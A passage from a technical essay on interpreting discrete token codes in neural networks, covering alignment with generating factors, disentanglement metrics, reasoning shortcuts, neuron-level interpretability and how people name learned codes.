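All three could solve the familiar version of the odd-one-out puzzle, but the token numbers took 77,000 training steps, compared with 27,000 for the other two. With new shapes and colours, the token numbers did much worse than the vectors.

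Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to several codes standing for the same colour. If codes 12 and 40 both mean blue, their vectors are probably similar, so a network that compares vectors can treat two blue objects as alike, which it couldn't do from the numbers alone. The gap may also have a second cause. If a code appears only with colours missing from the second network's training, that network hasn't learned how to respond to it. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The older patch codes showed a similar gap, with 24.0 percent for the numbers and 55.6 percent for the vectors, so it isn't limited to codes for objects.

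The CLEVR-Hard results fit this account. The second network had already encountered every property value, so it could learn what each number meant, and the gap between numbers and vectors shrank from 52 points to about 7.

The same table contains good evidence for discrete codes. On the puzzle, the codebook vectors beat SysBinder's continuous blocks by more than 30 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that continuous blocks represent the same colour slightly differently each time, and that the second network can learn to rely on these accidental differences. Replacing each block with a fixed vector removes many of them. The benefit depends on the task. On CLEVR-Hard, the vectors were only a point better than SysBinder for new combinations and almost four points worse for familiar objects.

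So making the codes discrete helped on one task, but mostly when the next network also received the codes' vectors. Much of the useful information was in the distances between these vectors, which a person can't see by reading "17, 4, 52". Naming the codes restores some of this information, because someone who has labelled codes 12 and 40 "blue" knows that they match. But the labels "red", "orange" and "blue" don't show whether the network represents orange as close to red, and that could matter a great deal for predicting which objects it will confuse.

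A reader needs some access to the vectors as well as the tokens. *Neural Concept Binder* lets users look up which codes are closest to a given code. If codes that seem unrelated to a human turn out to be neighbours, this can also expose a fault in the continuous blocks. This is useful, but it means going back to the continuous space that the tokens were supposed to replace.

### Properties without natural boundaries

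Shape in CLEVR has three values, so a codebook can in principle have one code for each, but position is continuous, so each code has to cover a range of positions. If *K* codes divide a line of length *L* evenly, each covers a stretch of length *L*/*K*, and using the middle of that stretch as the position gives an error of up to *L*/(2*K*). With 64 codes for horizontal position in a 128-by-128-pixel image, each code covers two pixels, so the error is at most one pixel. If one block has to encode both horizontal and vertical position, the same 64 codes make an eight-by-eight grid of squares 16 pixels wide. Two cubes one pixel apart may then get different tokens because a boundary runs between them, while two cubes 15 pixels apart may get the same token.

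Nothing in the scene marks the boundary between two codes, so the regions on either side have no obvious names. Greater precision makes the codes harder to interpret, because halving the error along a line doubles the number of codes to learn. The code numbers also don't follow spatial order. Code 31 may cover the strip next to code 8's, and only the vectors would show this. The same difficulty arises with pose, the way an object is turned, and in practice with colour in CLEVR-Hard, where the 137 shades are close to a continuum.

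Large vision models seem to contain many representations of this kind. Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a walking wolf whose representation in a vision model moves as the animal does. The wolf, its parts and its position in space share a single continuous region. A codebook could divide this movement into discrete frames, but that would hide the smoothness that makes it intelligible.

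*Probing the Latent World* similarly attached a codebook of eight entries to a frozen video model. Clips of different actions used mostly the same codes in somewhat different proportions. The codes shared at most 0.117 bits of information with the type of action, whereas telling two equally common actions apart perfectly would take one bit. The differences in proportions were statistically clear, but a single code was not enough to identify the action.

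Wu and colleagues suggest combining discrete codes with continuous values, which would make representations easier for people to read. A block that gave an object's distance from the left edge as 0.31 would be easier to read than one that encoded it with 64 arbitrary codes. Ordinary representations are hard to read because no one knows what each number measures, not because the numbers are continuous.

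### The case for reading neurons directly

If the numbers in an ordinary network already measure recognisable things, there is less reason to train it to use tokens. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that neuron activations mostly do. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

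After ordinary improvements to the design of an older image network, with the same size and training data, Cammarata finds 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. This contradicts what most researchers in the field had believed. Their standard example was a neuron in the old network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They usually explained it by *superposition*, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Cammarata now blames the old network's architecture and poor tools.

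The rotation argument against readable entries is also weaker for neurons than for other internal states, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Rotating the values before that step would generally change the result. This gives individual neurons a special status, but it doesn't guarantee that they mean anything.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a separate study from Anthropic's fellows programme, supports the same conclusion. It examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

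Neurons may even be closer to discrete than their formula suggests. In a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the specialised blocks of another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. For many purposes, one could therefore treat most neurons as off. Oikarinen and Weng's earlier paper, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found instead that a neuron's highest activations account for very little of its effect, and that weaker ones often come from different inputs. The papers may disagree partly because they differ on which activations count as high. Tigges and colleagues include roughly the top and bottom 3 percent of a neuron's range.

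Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90 percent figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how leading models work.

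The more serious difficulty for a reader is the number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each piece of text to keep its error from rising by more than 2.9 percent. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000, and the largest needed about 286,000. Larger models needed more neurons in total but a smaller share of the ones they had.

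A CLEVR-Easy picture, by comparison, has 32 tokens. The comparison favours tokens, because a language model with 27 billion parameters does far more than a model that redraws coloured blocks. Still, it suggests that the best remaining argument for tokens is that there are few of them and that, in a design like Wu and colleagues', everything the decoder receives passes through them. Sparse autoencoders don't clearly improve on neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a language model's computation about as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and neurons don't require a second network.

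## When tokens line up with object properties, and how this is measured

A short row of tokens is worth reading only if each token stands for something a person would recognise. Marconato and colleagues give this requirement a precise form, which they call alignment. They suppose that a scene has generating factors *G*₁, …, *G*ₙ, such as an object's colour, its shape and the position of the lamp, and that the network turns the scene into parts *M*₁, …, *M*ₖ. In a token system, each part is the code in one block. The parts are aligned with the factors if each part has the form

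*M*ⱼ = *μ*ⱼ(*G*ᵢ, *N*ⱼ)

where *G*ᵢ is a single factor and *N*ⱼ is independent random noise. Two conditions apply:

- D1: each part depends on one factor only. While that factor stays fixed, the part stays the same, whatever anyone does to the other factors.
- D2: the map *μ*ⱼ is monotonic on average. As the factor increases, the average value of the part always rises or always falls.

Every factor that people want to read needs at least one part, and it may have several.

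The definition comes from a picture of how people name things. Someone has a knob for each factor and a display of the network's parts. They turn the size knob, see which part changes, and call that part "size". D1 means that no other knob changes that part, and D2 means that the person can predict which way it will change. The person's concepts may differ from the generating factors, but the factors are easier to test against because the rendering software records them.

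Marconato and colleagues prove that D1 is equivalent to disentanglement, but D1 alone is too weak. Suppose one block encodes only horizontal position, with eight codes for eight strips of the picture. From left to right, the codes might run from 1 to 8 in order, or 5, 2, 8, 1, 7, 3, 6, 4. D1 holds in both cases, but in the second, someone who knows the codes for two strips can't guess the code for the strip between them. D1 even holds for a token that is always 5, since nothing in the scene changes it.

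D2 as written makes no sense for shape, because a cube is neither more nor less than a sphere. For such cases, Marconato and colleagues give a second version of the definition, which works on groups of variables. Instead of being monotonic, the map must be invertible, so that one can recover the factor from the average value of the part, and *simulatable*, meaning that a person can follow it in their head. Whether a map is simulatable depends on the person, so they suggest testing this with user studies.

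For a shape token, this means a short list in which no two shapes share a code. Three arbitrary codes for three shapes are easy to learn. A map from the 137 colours of CLEVR-Hard to 137 arbitrary codes would also be invertible, but few people could follow it without looking it up. The word "average" also allows ambiguous codes. If cubes get code 17 nine times in ten and spheres get it one time in ten, the averages differ and the map counts as invertible, yet a reader who sees a single 17 may still get the shape wrong. For tokens, it seems better to require that each code go with only one value of the property.

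### Decodable is weaker than aligned

Researchers often test tokens by training a probe to read properties from them. A probe can succeed even when no token stands for the property. Take a world with two colours and two shapes, all four combinations equally common, and let token 2 give the shape while token 1 gives colour XOR shape ("exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1). With red and cube as 0 and blue and sphere as 1, the codes are:

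| Object | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 0 | 0 |
| Red sphere | 1 | 1 |
| Blue cube | 1 | 0 |
| Blue sphere | 0 | 1 |

A decision tree given both tokens predicts colour perfectly, because the object is red when the tokens are equal and blue otherwise. But token 1 is 0 for both red cubes and blue spheres, so it can't be used alone to predict either colour or shape. Colour is *decodable* from this pair of tokens, but the tokens aren't aligned with it.

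The result also depends on the probe. A linear probe, which gives each token a weight and adds them up, can get at most three of the four kinds of object right. So "colour is decodable" always means decodable by a particular kind of probe, and success with a more powerful probe is weaker evidence that a person could read the colour from the tokens.

### What each measure misses

Several measures are meant to capture alignment more closely than probe accuracy does. What they miss is easiest to see in small cases, such as four designs for the same world of two colours and two shapes. In the clean design, token 1 encodes colour and token 2 encodes shape. The XOR design is the one described above. In the merged design, token 1 has four codes, one for each combination of colour and shape, and token 2 never changes. The copied design is the clean one with a third token that repeats the colour.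 Only the clean and copied designs satisfy D1.

| | Clean | XOR | Merged | Copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree on all tokens, accuracy for colour | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cluster purity for colour, best token | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Mutual information gap | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| InfoM | 1 | undefined | 0 | 1 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0.19 or 0.46 | 0 | 1 |
| Interventional change (0 is best) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

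*Cluster purity* treats each code as a cluster of objects. For each code, one counts the objects that have its most common colour, then adds up these counts and divides by the total number of objects. Purity reveals the XOR token but not the merged one, whose codes each contain a single colour and a single shape. It also rises with the number of codes, and reaches 100 percent if every object has its own code.

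The *mutual information gap* measures how many bits of information each token carries about a factor. For each factor, it subtracts the second-highest figure from the highest and divides the result by the factor's total information. The gap is large when one token carries much more information about a factor, such as colour, than any other token does. The merged design gets a perfect score because the calculation doesn't penalise a token for encoding shape as well as colour. The copied design gets a lower score, even though both colour tokens are correctly named and the definition of alignment allows copies. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) makes the general point that the gap measures only whether each factor is encoded in one part of the representation, not whether each part encodes only one factor.

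That paper proposes a set of three measures, InfoMEC, which suits discrete codes well. Information is easy to estimate for codes, since one only has to count how often each code occurs with each property value. For continuous parts the estimate is harder. Earlier researchers sorted the values into bins, but the result then depends heavily on the bins, so the paper uses a method based on nearest neighbours instead. The most important of the three measures is InfoM. For each token *j* it compares the factor the token reveals most about with all the factors together:

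maxᵢ *I*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ *I*ᵢⱼ

Here *I*ᵢⱼ is the share of factor *i*'s information that token *j* carries. InfoM averages these ratios over the tokens and rescales the result, so that 1 means one factor per token and 0 means an even spread across factors. The merged design correctly scores 0. With XOR, however, token 1 carries no information about either factor on its own, so its ratio is zero divided by zero. In a real sample, chance would make both figures slightly positive, and the ratio could take almost any value.

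*DCI*, short for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, avoids this by considering the tokens jointly. For each factor, a predictor is trained on all the tokens, and DCI measures how much it relies on each one. With decision trees, reliance is often the share of splits that use the token. DCI gives low scores to both of the bad designs here, but in the XOR design it identifies the wrong token as mixed. The tree for colour needs both tokens and the tree for shape needs only token 2, so token 1 appears to encode only colour, while token 2, which actually encodes only shape, appears mixed. The score also depends on which token the colour tree happens to split on first, which is why the table gives two figures. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* reports a similar problem in practice, with scores that are highly sensitive to settings such as tree depth.

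DCI also has a linear version. Marconato and colleagues point out that a perfect score on it implies both D1 and D2, though it misses relations that are monotonic but curved. The linear version doesn't suit raw token numbers, because their order is arbitrary.

*Interventional robustness* tests D1 directly. One fixes the colour, changes everything else, and records how far the token's distribution shifts. In the XOR design with colour fixed at red, token 1 is 0 half the time when the shape varies and always 0 when the shape is fixed as a cube, a shift of 0.5. Fixing the shape and varying the colour gives the same result. The measure sorts all four designs correctly. But it requires changing one factor at a time, which is easy with rendering software and usually impossible with photographs. It also gives a perfect score to a token that never changes, and it does not test D2.

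Marconato and colleagues therefore recommend measuring D2 separately, by checking whether larger changes in a factor produce larger changes in the average representation. This works for position, but changes in shape can't be ranked by size, so a table of codes against shapes is more useful there.

*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) concluded that the measures then in use could give low scores to disentangled representations and high scores to entangled ones. In practice, newer measures often agree with each other. Across the models in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, for example, InfoM and the corresponding DCI score had a rank correlation of 0.80. Real networks may rarely be as contrived as the XOR design, but a single score can't rule out such a case.

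These measures provide some evidence that discrete codes help. The same paper trained an autoencoder in which each part of the representation is a number from its own list of ten, and compared it with others on four sets of images.

| InfoM | Average of four sets | MPI3D only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Standard vector quantization | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| One number per part, ten values | 0.76 | 0.61 |

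MPI3D contains pictures of a real robotic apparatus, so the benefit isn't limited to rendered scenes. On that set, though, the score for reading the factors with a linear probe fell from 0.72 to 0.63. The benefit was largest when each code was a single number, whereas the object-based token systems use a long vector for each code. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) also found notably lower disentanglement when it replaced single numbers with vectors. These results are in tension with the finding that the distances between code vectors help a second network to generalise.

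### The evidence for object tokens

Wu and colleagues give no disentanglement score for the Neural Language of Thought Model. Their evidence for alignment is mainly two sets of pictures from CLEVR-Easy. For the first set, they took one scene, replaced a single code with each of sixteen alternatives from its codebook, and had the decoder redraw the scene each time. Changing a code in one slot did not affect the other objects. Block 7 changed only an object's colour, except that a cylinder once disappeared. Block 1 moved the object left and right. Block 3 moved it sideways, forwards and backwards, and also changed its size.

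Block 3 isn't necessarily a failure, because distance and apparent size are nearly the same factor in these scenes, and the group version of the definition lets a block mix the coordinates of a position. A bigger limitation is that swapping codes shows how the decoder turns codes into pictures, while alignment concerns how the encoder turns objects into codes. The decoder might use block 7 only for colour even if the encoder's choice among several codes for teal also depended on shape.

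The second set of pictures does test the encoder. Wu and colleagues ran 1,000 images through it and displayed objects that had received particular codes. In block 7, three codes corresponded to grey, purple and teal, which matches the results of the swaps. But they showed only three codes from each of two blocks, 6 of the model's 512, and readers can't tell how typical those are.

In a bachelor's thesis, *On Learning Representations in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu (2025) did the same kind of inspection on a system that learns to play Atari games, examining its codes for patches of the screen. The codes weren't aligned with object properties. A single code tended to change several things in the picture, its effect could depend on the other codes, and changing one attribute of an object usually took several codes. Two ways of finding the codes relevant to an attribute, one based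 on clustering and the other on predictors, gave different results.

Measuring a statistical link between codes and categories isn't enough either. The frozen video model in *Probing the Latent World* had such a link between codes and types of action, but a single code revealed very little about the action.

The best-known numerical comparison comes from *Neural Concept Binder*, which trains separate decision trees to predict an object's colour, shape, size and material from all of its tokens, then averages the four accuracies. On CLEVR, guessing would score 36.5 percent.

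| Training examples | Continuous SysBinder blocks | Neural Concept Binder tokens | Wu and colleagues' tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 98.9% | 97.3% | 54.1% |
| 200 | 97.6% | 96.8% | 50.2% |
| 50 | 93.3% | 94.7% | 43.6% |
| 20 | 79.1% | 88.6% | 41.5% |

With 2,000 examples, the Neural Concept Binder's tokens preserve nearly everything about the four properties that the trees could get from the continuous blocks. This is good evidence that the tokens contain the information, but each tree uses all the tokens at once, so it would also get 100 percent on the XOR design. A low score is more conclusive, because a person is unlikely to read a property from one token if a tree can't recover it from all of them together. The 54.1 percent score is therefore evidence against alignment in Wu and colleagues' model, while the Neural Concept Binder's 97.3 percent is only consistent with it.

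The low score may not be typical of the model. Scores varied widely across three runs, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points. Wu and colleagues developed their model on versions of CLEVR with larger objects, and on one of these, CLEVR-Easy, it scored 84.4 percent on the same test. That is about 80 percent of the way from chance to a perfect score, while its score on the original CLEVR was 28 percent of the way.

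Marconato and colleagues estimate that learning how an unaligned representation encodes ℓ yes-or-no concepts may take up to 2^ℓ examples, while an aligned one requires only a number proportional to ℓ. Twenty examples can show at most 20 of CLEVR's 96 kinds of object, so if a token had a separate code for every combination, a decision tree would see mostly unfamiliar codes in the test and do badly. The Neural Concept Binder's tokens score 88.6 percent with 20 examples (bottom row of the table), so they are probably much closer to the clean design than to the merged one. The experimenters also tried k-means, a simpler clustering method, which still scored 97.3 percent with 2,000 examples but only 73.5 percent with 20. The usual large-sample test therefore didn't reveal that one set of codes was much easier to learn than the other.

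There are also direct signs of imperfect alignment. People who inspected some of the Neural Concept Binder's codes described one as "red or grey", which breaks D2 because two colours share a code, and another as "small or blue", which breaks D1 because the code responds to two different properties.

A more informative test would need little extra work. One could train a tree on each block separately, report how well the best single block predicts each property, and then re-render the same scene with one property altered to see which codes change.

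### Why training doesn't guarantee alignment

In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that even perfect training on unlabelled data can't guarantee disentanglement unless something else narrows down the solutions. Their theorem applies to two or more continuous, statistically independent factors. There are infinitely many one-to-one ways to scramble such factors so that every new variable depends on every original factor but the new variables have the same joint distribution as the originals.

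A simple case is two independent factors *a* and *b* that both follow the standard bell curve. The mixtures (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2 are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Any pictures that can be generated from *a* and *b* can also be generated, equally often, from the mixtures. The pictures alone therefore give no reason to prefer one pair to the other.

The theorem doesn't directly cover tokens, because they are discrete, but the XOR design creates the same problem. When all four objects are equally common, its four pairs of tokens are too, as in the clean design. Both designs use the same number of codes, and a decoder can undo the XOR and draw every picture correctly, so a network trained only to rebuild pictures would have the same error with either design. Separate blocks don't rule out XOR, because the image network that supplies them can mix colour and shape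 first.

Still, the scores above show that unsupervised training often comes reasonably close. Marconato and colleagues say that it needs an appropriate bias, and that the main challenge is to determine what the bias should be. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* relies on a preference for simplicity. It penalises large network weights, on the conjecture that the simplest way to produce the pictures is close to the true one. Disentanglement suffered when the experimenters removed either this penalty or the discrete codes. An XOR takes more computation than a plain colour code, so a preference for simplicity should help, but nobody has proved that it is enough for the object-based systems.

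### Right answers from wrong tokens

A task does not always determine what the tokens mean. If a network must answer questions about colour and shape, and a fixed logical rule computes the answers from its tokens, wrong tokens can often still produce right answers. A *reasoning shortcut* is a case in which the network gets the answers right and obeys the rule, but its tokens mean the wrong things.

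*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the problem, gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that labels every pedestrian as a red light still stops whenever it should. Even data with every combination of lights and pedestrians won't reveal the mistake. But if someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance won't stop for pedestrians because the network takes them for red lights.

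For example, a picture might show two objects, each a cube or a sphere, and the network has one shape token for each object. The fixed rule is to answer "same" if the tokens match and "different" if they don't. The only feedback during training is whether the answers were right.

1. There are four possible pictures: cube–cube, sphere–sphere, cube–sphere and sphere–cube.
2. For cube–cube, the tokens can be cube–cube or sphere–sphere, since both give the answer "same". The same two options exist for sphere–sphere.
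3. For each of the other two pictures, the tokens can be cube–sphere or sphere–cube.
4. This makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to answer every question correctly. One is the intended way and the other 15 are shortcuts.

In twelve of the fifteen, at least one token depends on both objects, so D1 fails. Suppose the network must read each object separately and in the same way, as slot-based systems roughly do. It can then label both shapes correctly, swap the two labels, label everything a cube, or label everything a sphere. The last two always lead to the answer "same", so training eliminates them. The only remaining shortcut is the swap, which labels every cube "sphere" and every sphere "cube". A single labelled cube would expose it, but further same-or-different questions never would.

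That last shortcut is harmless for tokens without names, because it doesn't matter whether cubes get code 17 or code 9 as long as people look at examples before naming the codes. The shortcut becomes a problem when the names are set in advance, as they are whenever a program already contains a rule about cubes.

In the general result, likewise, the number of shortcuts is the number of concept relabellings that the network could learn and that leave every training answer unchanged, minus one for the correct labelling. If this number is zero, the training task allows only the intended meanings, apart from solutions that mix several labellings. Ruling those out requires a further assumption, roughly that the rule gives a less confident answer when the network is uncertain between concepts that lead to different answers. The count can grow very quickly. If *M* combinations of concepts lead to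 the same answer, they multiply the number of possible labellings by *M*^*M*, which is 256 when *M* is 4.

Recent work has looked for practical ways to show that the number of shortcuts is zero. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. Exchanging "cube" and "sphere" everywhere doesn't change the same-or-different rule, and this symmetry allows the swap. The paper proves when shortcuts can and cannot exist, and gives algorithms for checking and repairing a set of rules. These results apply when people write the rules themselves.

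The task is harder when the network also learns the rule that maps concepts to answers, because it can then compensate for odd concepts with an odd rule. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which training still determines both the concepts and the rule. In its experiments, existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even with several countermeasures combined. The object-based token systems are closer to this case, because their decoders are trained together with the representations they decode.

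When the data can't settle which labelling is right, a network's probabilities could reflect that uncertainty. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as equal probability for every concept that the training answers don't distinguish. In the driving example, "pedestrian" and "red light" would get equal weight. Networks that predict each concept independently tend to settle on one of them without evidence. A hard token has the same defect by design, because it names a single code and can't indicate that another would have fitted the training data equally well.

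## Whether a token deserves the name people give it

A token can match a generating factor exactly, yet a particular person may be unable to name it. Marconato and colleagues therefore separate the generating factors from the concepts that a person uses to describe the image. An apple looks ripe because of biological processes that few people could describe. Most people call the apple red, a concept they find easy because it has long been useful to them. People's concepts also depend on their training and on what they want to know, so two people may describe the same picture quite differently.

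On this view, a token deserves its name if its meaning matches, or nearly matches, the person's own concept of that name. The measures in the previous section aren't enough to show this, because they compare tokens with generating factors. The difference between a generating factor and a person's concept hardly matters for the shapes and colours in CLEVR, but it matters a great deal for x-rays.

### Passing a name across

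Name transfer, Marconato and colleagues' method of turning knobs and watching the tokens, also works with a person's own concepts. Suppose someone turns the colour knob of a CLEVR scene from red to blue, and only block 3 changes, from 17 to 9. They can then call block 3 "colour", code 17 "red" and code 9 "blue". If D1 and D2 hold, they should also be able to predict what the next turn of the knob will do. With photographs, people instead collect labelled pictures, run them through the network and look for tokens that match the labels.

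Some concepts are causally linked. Heating metal changes its colour, for example, so changing a network's temperature token should also change its colour token. Marconato and colleagues describe a network whose temperature and colour tokens both follow the right concepts, but overwriting the temperature token leaves the colour token unchanged. Although the names would be right for reading the tokens, they would mislead someone who edits the temperature token and expects the colour token to change.

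Now suppose the person can't tell red from green. When they turn the colour knob from red to green, the picture looks the same to them, but the code changes from 17 to 22. They will probably conclude that the network has two codes for one colour. They are correct for their own purposes, but most other people would lose the distinction between red and green if they used the same names. A network can also lack a distinction that the person sees. One trained on black-and-white pictures has no token that could be named "red".

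The doctor and the patient see the same things but differ in what they know. A pathologist understands the concept "intraepithelial" (within the layer of cells that lines an organ) and can check whether a token follows it. The patient doesn't have that concept, so even after hearing the word they can't predict when the token will appear. Users can also fail to predict a token with a familiar name, and may not realize why, because the labels in an existing dataset may use that name for something other than what the user means.

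Marconato and colleagues point out that people often communicate well without fully agreeing on what their words mean, and that only the concepts used in explanations need to match people's own. A program that judges whether apples are ripe may need a reliable code for red but not for blue.

### Rival names for the same code

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue". Something is grue if people examine it before a certain date and it is green, or if they don't examine it before then and it is blue. If that date is in the future, every emerald found to be green so far is also grue. The evidence therefore fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", though the two claims imply different colors for emeralds first examined after the date.

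Tokens have more ordinary versions of this problem. Every object in CLEVR-Easy is large and made of metal, so a code that appears with every purple object could mean "purple", "purple metal" or "large and purple". More CLEVR-Easy pictures could not show which name is right, but a picture of a small purple rubber sphere might. Knobs can produce combinations that a collection of labelled pictures lacks, which is a good reason to prefer them. But people only turn the knobs they have thought of. If the code also depends on the lamp and nobody moves the lamp, the name "purple" will pass every test even though it fails under different lighting.

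Goodman's answer was that "green" is better *entrenched* than "grue", because people have used it in many successful predictions. That may justify their expectations about emeralds, but it doesn't apply well to a network's codes, because training favoured whatever grouping worked on the training pictures, and in CLEVR-Easy "purple metal" worked exactly as well as "purple". It seems safer to treat a name as a prediction about new pictures and test it on pictures that distinguish it from the most plausible alternatives.

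### Tokens that resist naming

Even without such rivals, some real codes have no good name. *Neural Concept Binder* shows example pictures for every code in two blocks of a model trained on CLEVR-Easy. Block 2 seems to encode shape. Three of its codes correspond to the three shapes, but the examples for the fourth have no clear shape in common. Block 8 seems to encode colour, with one ambiguous code and two separate codes for purple.

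A second model, trained on the original CLEVR, is messier. The following are names that *Neural Concept Binder* gives for some of its codes, where the letter stands for the block:

| Code | Name after inspection |
|---|---|
| C4, O13, P6 | Gray (three separate codes) |
| H1 | Small |
| H4 | Blue |
| H5 | Red, or a kind of gray |
| O1 | Small, or blue |
| P2 | Blue, green or purple |

The duplicates are the easier problem. A person can call both codes in block 8 "purple" and lose nothing they care about, unless the choice between them carries other information.

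The ambiguous codes are harder to interpret. "Red or gray" is a correct name for H5, and a person could memorise it, but they would have to check another block to find out which colour the object is. If C4 also appears, the object is gray. H5 is therefore readable only in combination with other codes, which loses much of the appeal of having one token per property. Block H as a whole has no natural name, because some of its codes concern size and others colour.

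An ambiguous code may also represent a real feature that people have no word for, such as a particular combination of angle and distance. Or it may group inputs that didn't fit well in other clusters. The example pictures alone don't show which of these is true.

### Where the names come from

People usually name learned codes by looking at examples. *Neural Concept Binder* lets users view pictures that received a given code, compare them with pictures that received a different one, or swap one code for another and have the decoder redraw the object. In the published examples, swapping codes in block 2 changed an object's shape, while replacing a code's vector with another example of the same code did not.

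Small sets of examples can mislead. Suppose a code means "red", and someone inspects five random CLEVR objects that received it. CLEVR objects come in two equally common sizes, so the chance that all five are the same size is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. The same goes for material. The chance that the five match in size, material or both is therefore about 1 in 8. If they do, the person might call the code "small red" or "red metal". With ten examples, the chance of such a match falls to about 1 in 256. More examples solve this problem only when the properties vary independently, as they do in CLEVR but rarely in photographs.

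#### Matching codes to labels

When pictures already have labels, the obvious way to find the codes that go with a label is to count which codes appear most often in its pictures. In *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied image generators that draw a picture from a 16-by-16 grid of codes. They argue that counting often selects codes for the background. For example, the most frequent codes in pictures of dogs may represent sky or ground.

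The best version of a classifier trained to recognise 1,000 categories from the codes chose the right category 53 percent of the time. Measuring which codes affected its answer most produces a combination of codes for each category, so people could not fairly call any single code "dog".

In one of their examples, the prompt asked only for a doctor, and the generator's pictures contained on average 8.55 codes associated with white doctors and 2.32 associated with black doctors. This is useful evidence of a bias in the pictures. It doesn't show that any particular code means "white doctor", since the codes were associated with these groups because they helped a classifier tell two sets of pictures apart.

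#### Asking a language model

A language model can examine the examples instead of a person. *Neural Concept Binder* gave GPT-4 example pictures, asked it which properties mattered and then had it describe each object. A program checked the descriptions, marking a code for removal if its examples had no property in common and marking two codes for merging if their examples shared a property.

GPT-4's descriptions of the objects were too inconsistent for this to work well, and the procedure removed or merged too many codes. A single mistake can make a good code look meaningless. If a model describes the relevant property correctly 95 percent of the time and a code has ten examples, all ten descriptions will be right only about 60 percent of the time.

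Marconato and colleagues object more generally that names from language models and online sources may leave out a concept the user needs, or mix several people's meanings under one word, so they aren't guaranteed to match any particular person's concepts. A possible compromise is to start with generic labels and then adjust the network with a small number of labels from the person who will read it.

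#### Building the codebook from words

Making the codes English words from the start doesn't guarantee that the network uses the words correctly. Language Quantized AutoEncoders, which Hao Liu, Wilson Yan and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2023, use the word vectors of a trained language model as the codebook and learn to rebuild pictures from the chosen words. The reconstruction error depends on whether the network uses words consistently, not on whether it uses them as English speakers do. If the network encoded every picture of a dog as "senate", the decoder could learn to turn "senate" back into a dog.

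The system needs some other source of meaning to produce words that describe the picture. SPAE, another system from 2023, favours words that fit the picture by using CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. *V2C-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues) also uses CLIP, but doesn't train a codebook. It starts with common English words and combines some of them into short phrases such as "red apple" and "made of white fur". It then compares the words and phrases with a large set of unlabelled pictures and discards those that rarely match any picture well, which is meant to remove those that don't describe anything visible. For a new picture, it returns the words whose CLIP vectors are closest to the picture's own.

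The published examples describe the pictures. For passionflowers, the system selected "blue", "purple", "symmetrical" and "purple center". An earlier method that used GPT-3 to write descriptions produced "found in some parts of Africa", which may well be true but isn't visible in a photograph.

The main numerical test by He and colleagues measures how useful the words' similarity scores are for classification, not whether the words fit the pictures. They built a classifier on these scores, and it was right 85.6 percent of the time on average across ten sets of images, compared with 85.2 percent for a method based on GPT-3's descriptions and 86.9 percent for a classifier that used CLIP's features directly. The scores therefore contain the information needed for classification. But the scores for a few hundred badly chosen words could also preserve much of CLIP's information in a form a classifier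 could learn to use. The classifier also receives continuous scores rather than a discrete choice of words. A better test of the names would ask people which words fit the picture, with random words from the same list mixed in.

### Judging names for codes in language models

Names are harder to check in language models, because nobody has a list of the factors that generate a sentence. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) used three kinds of evidence instead in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*. Their system uses a language model's internal state at one layer to assign each word in a text to one of a few hundred codes, and it learns to predict the state at a later layer. They applied it to four language models and three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, whether a comment is toxic, and which of four topics a news story belongs to.

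The first measure was *label purity*, the share of a code's words that come from texts with its most common label. For film reviews in one of the models, RoBERTa, purity was 0.69, where random assignment would give about 0.50. For news topics it was 0.35, against 0.25 for random assignment. The same word can also get different codes in different contexts. In one negative review, "entertainment" received a code with 91 percent of its words from negative reviews. In a positive review, it received a code with 97 percent of its words from positive reviews.

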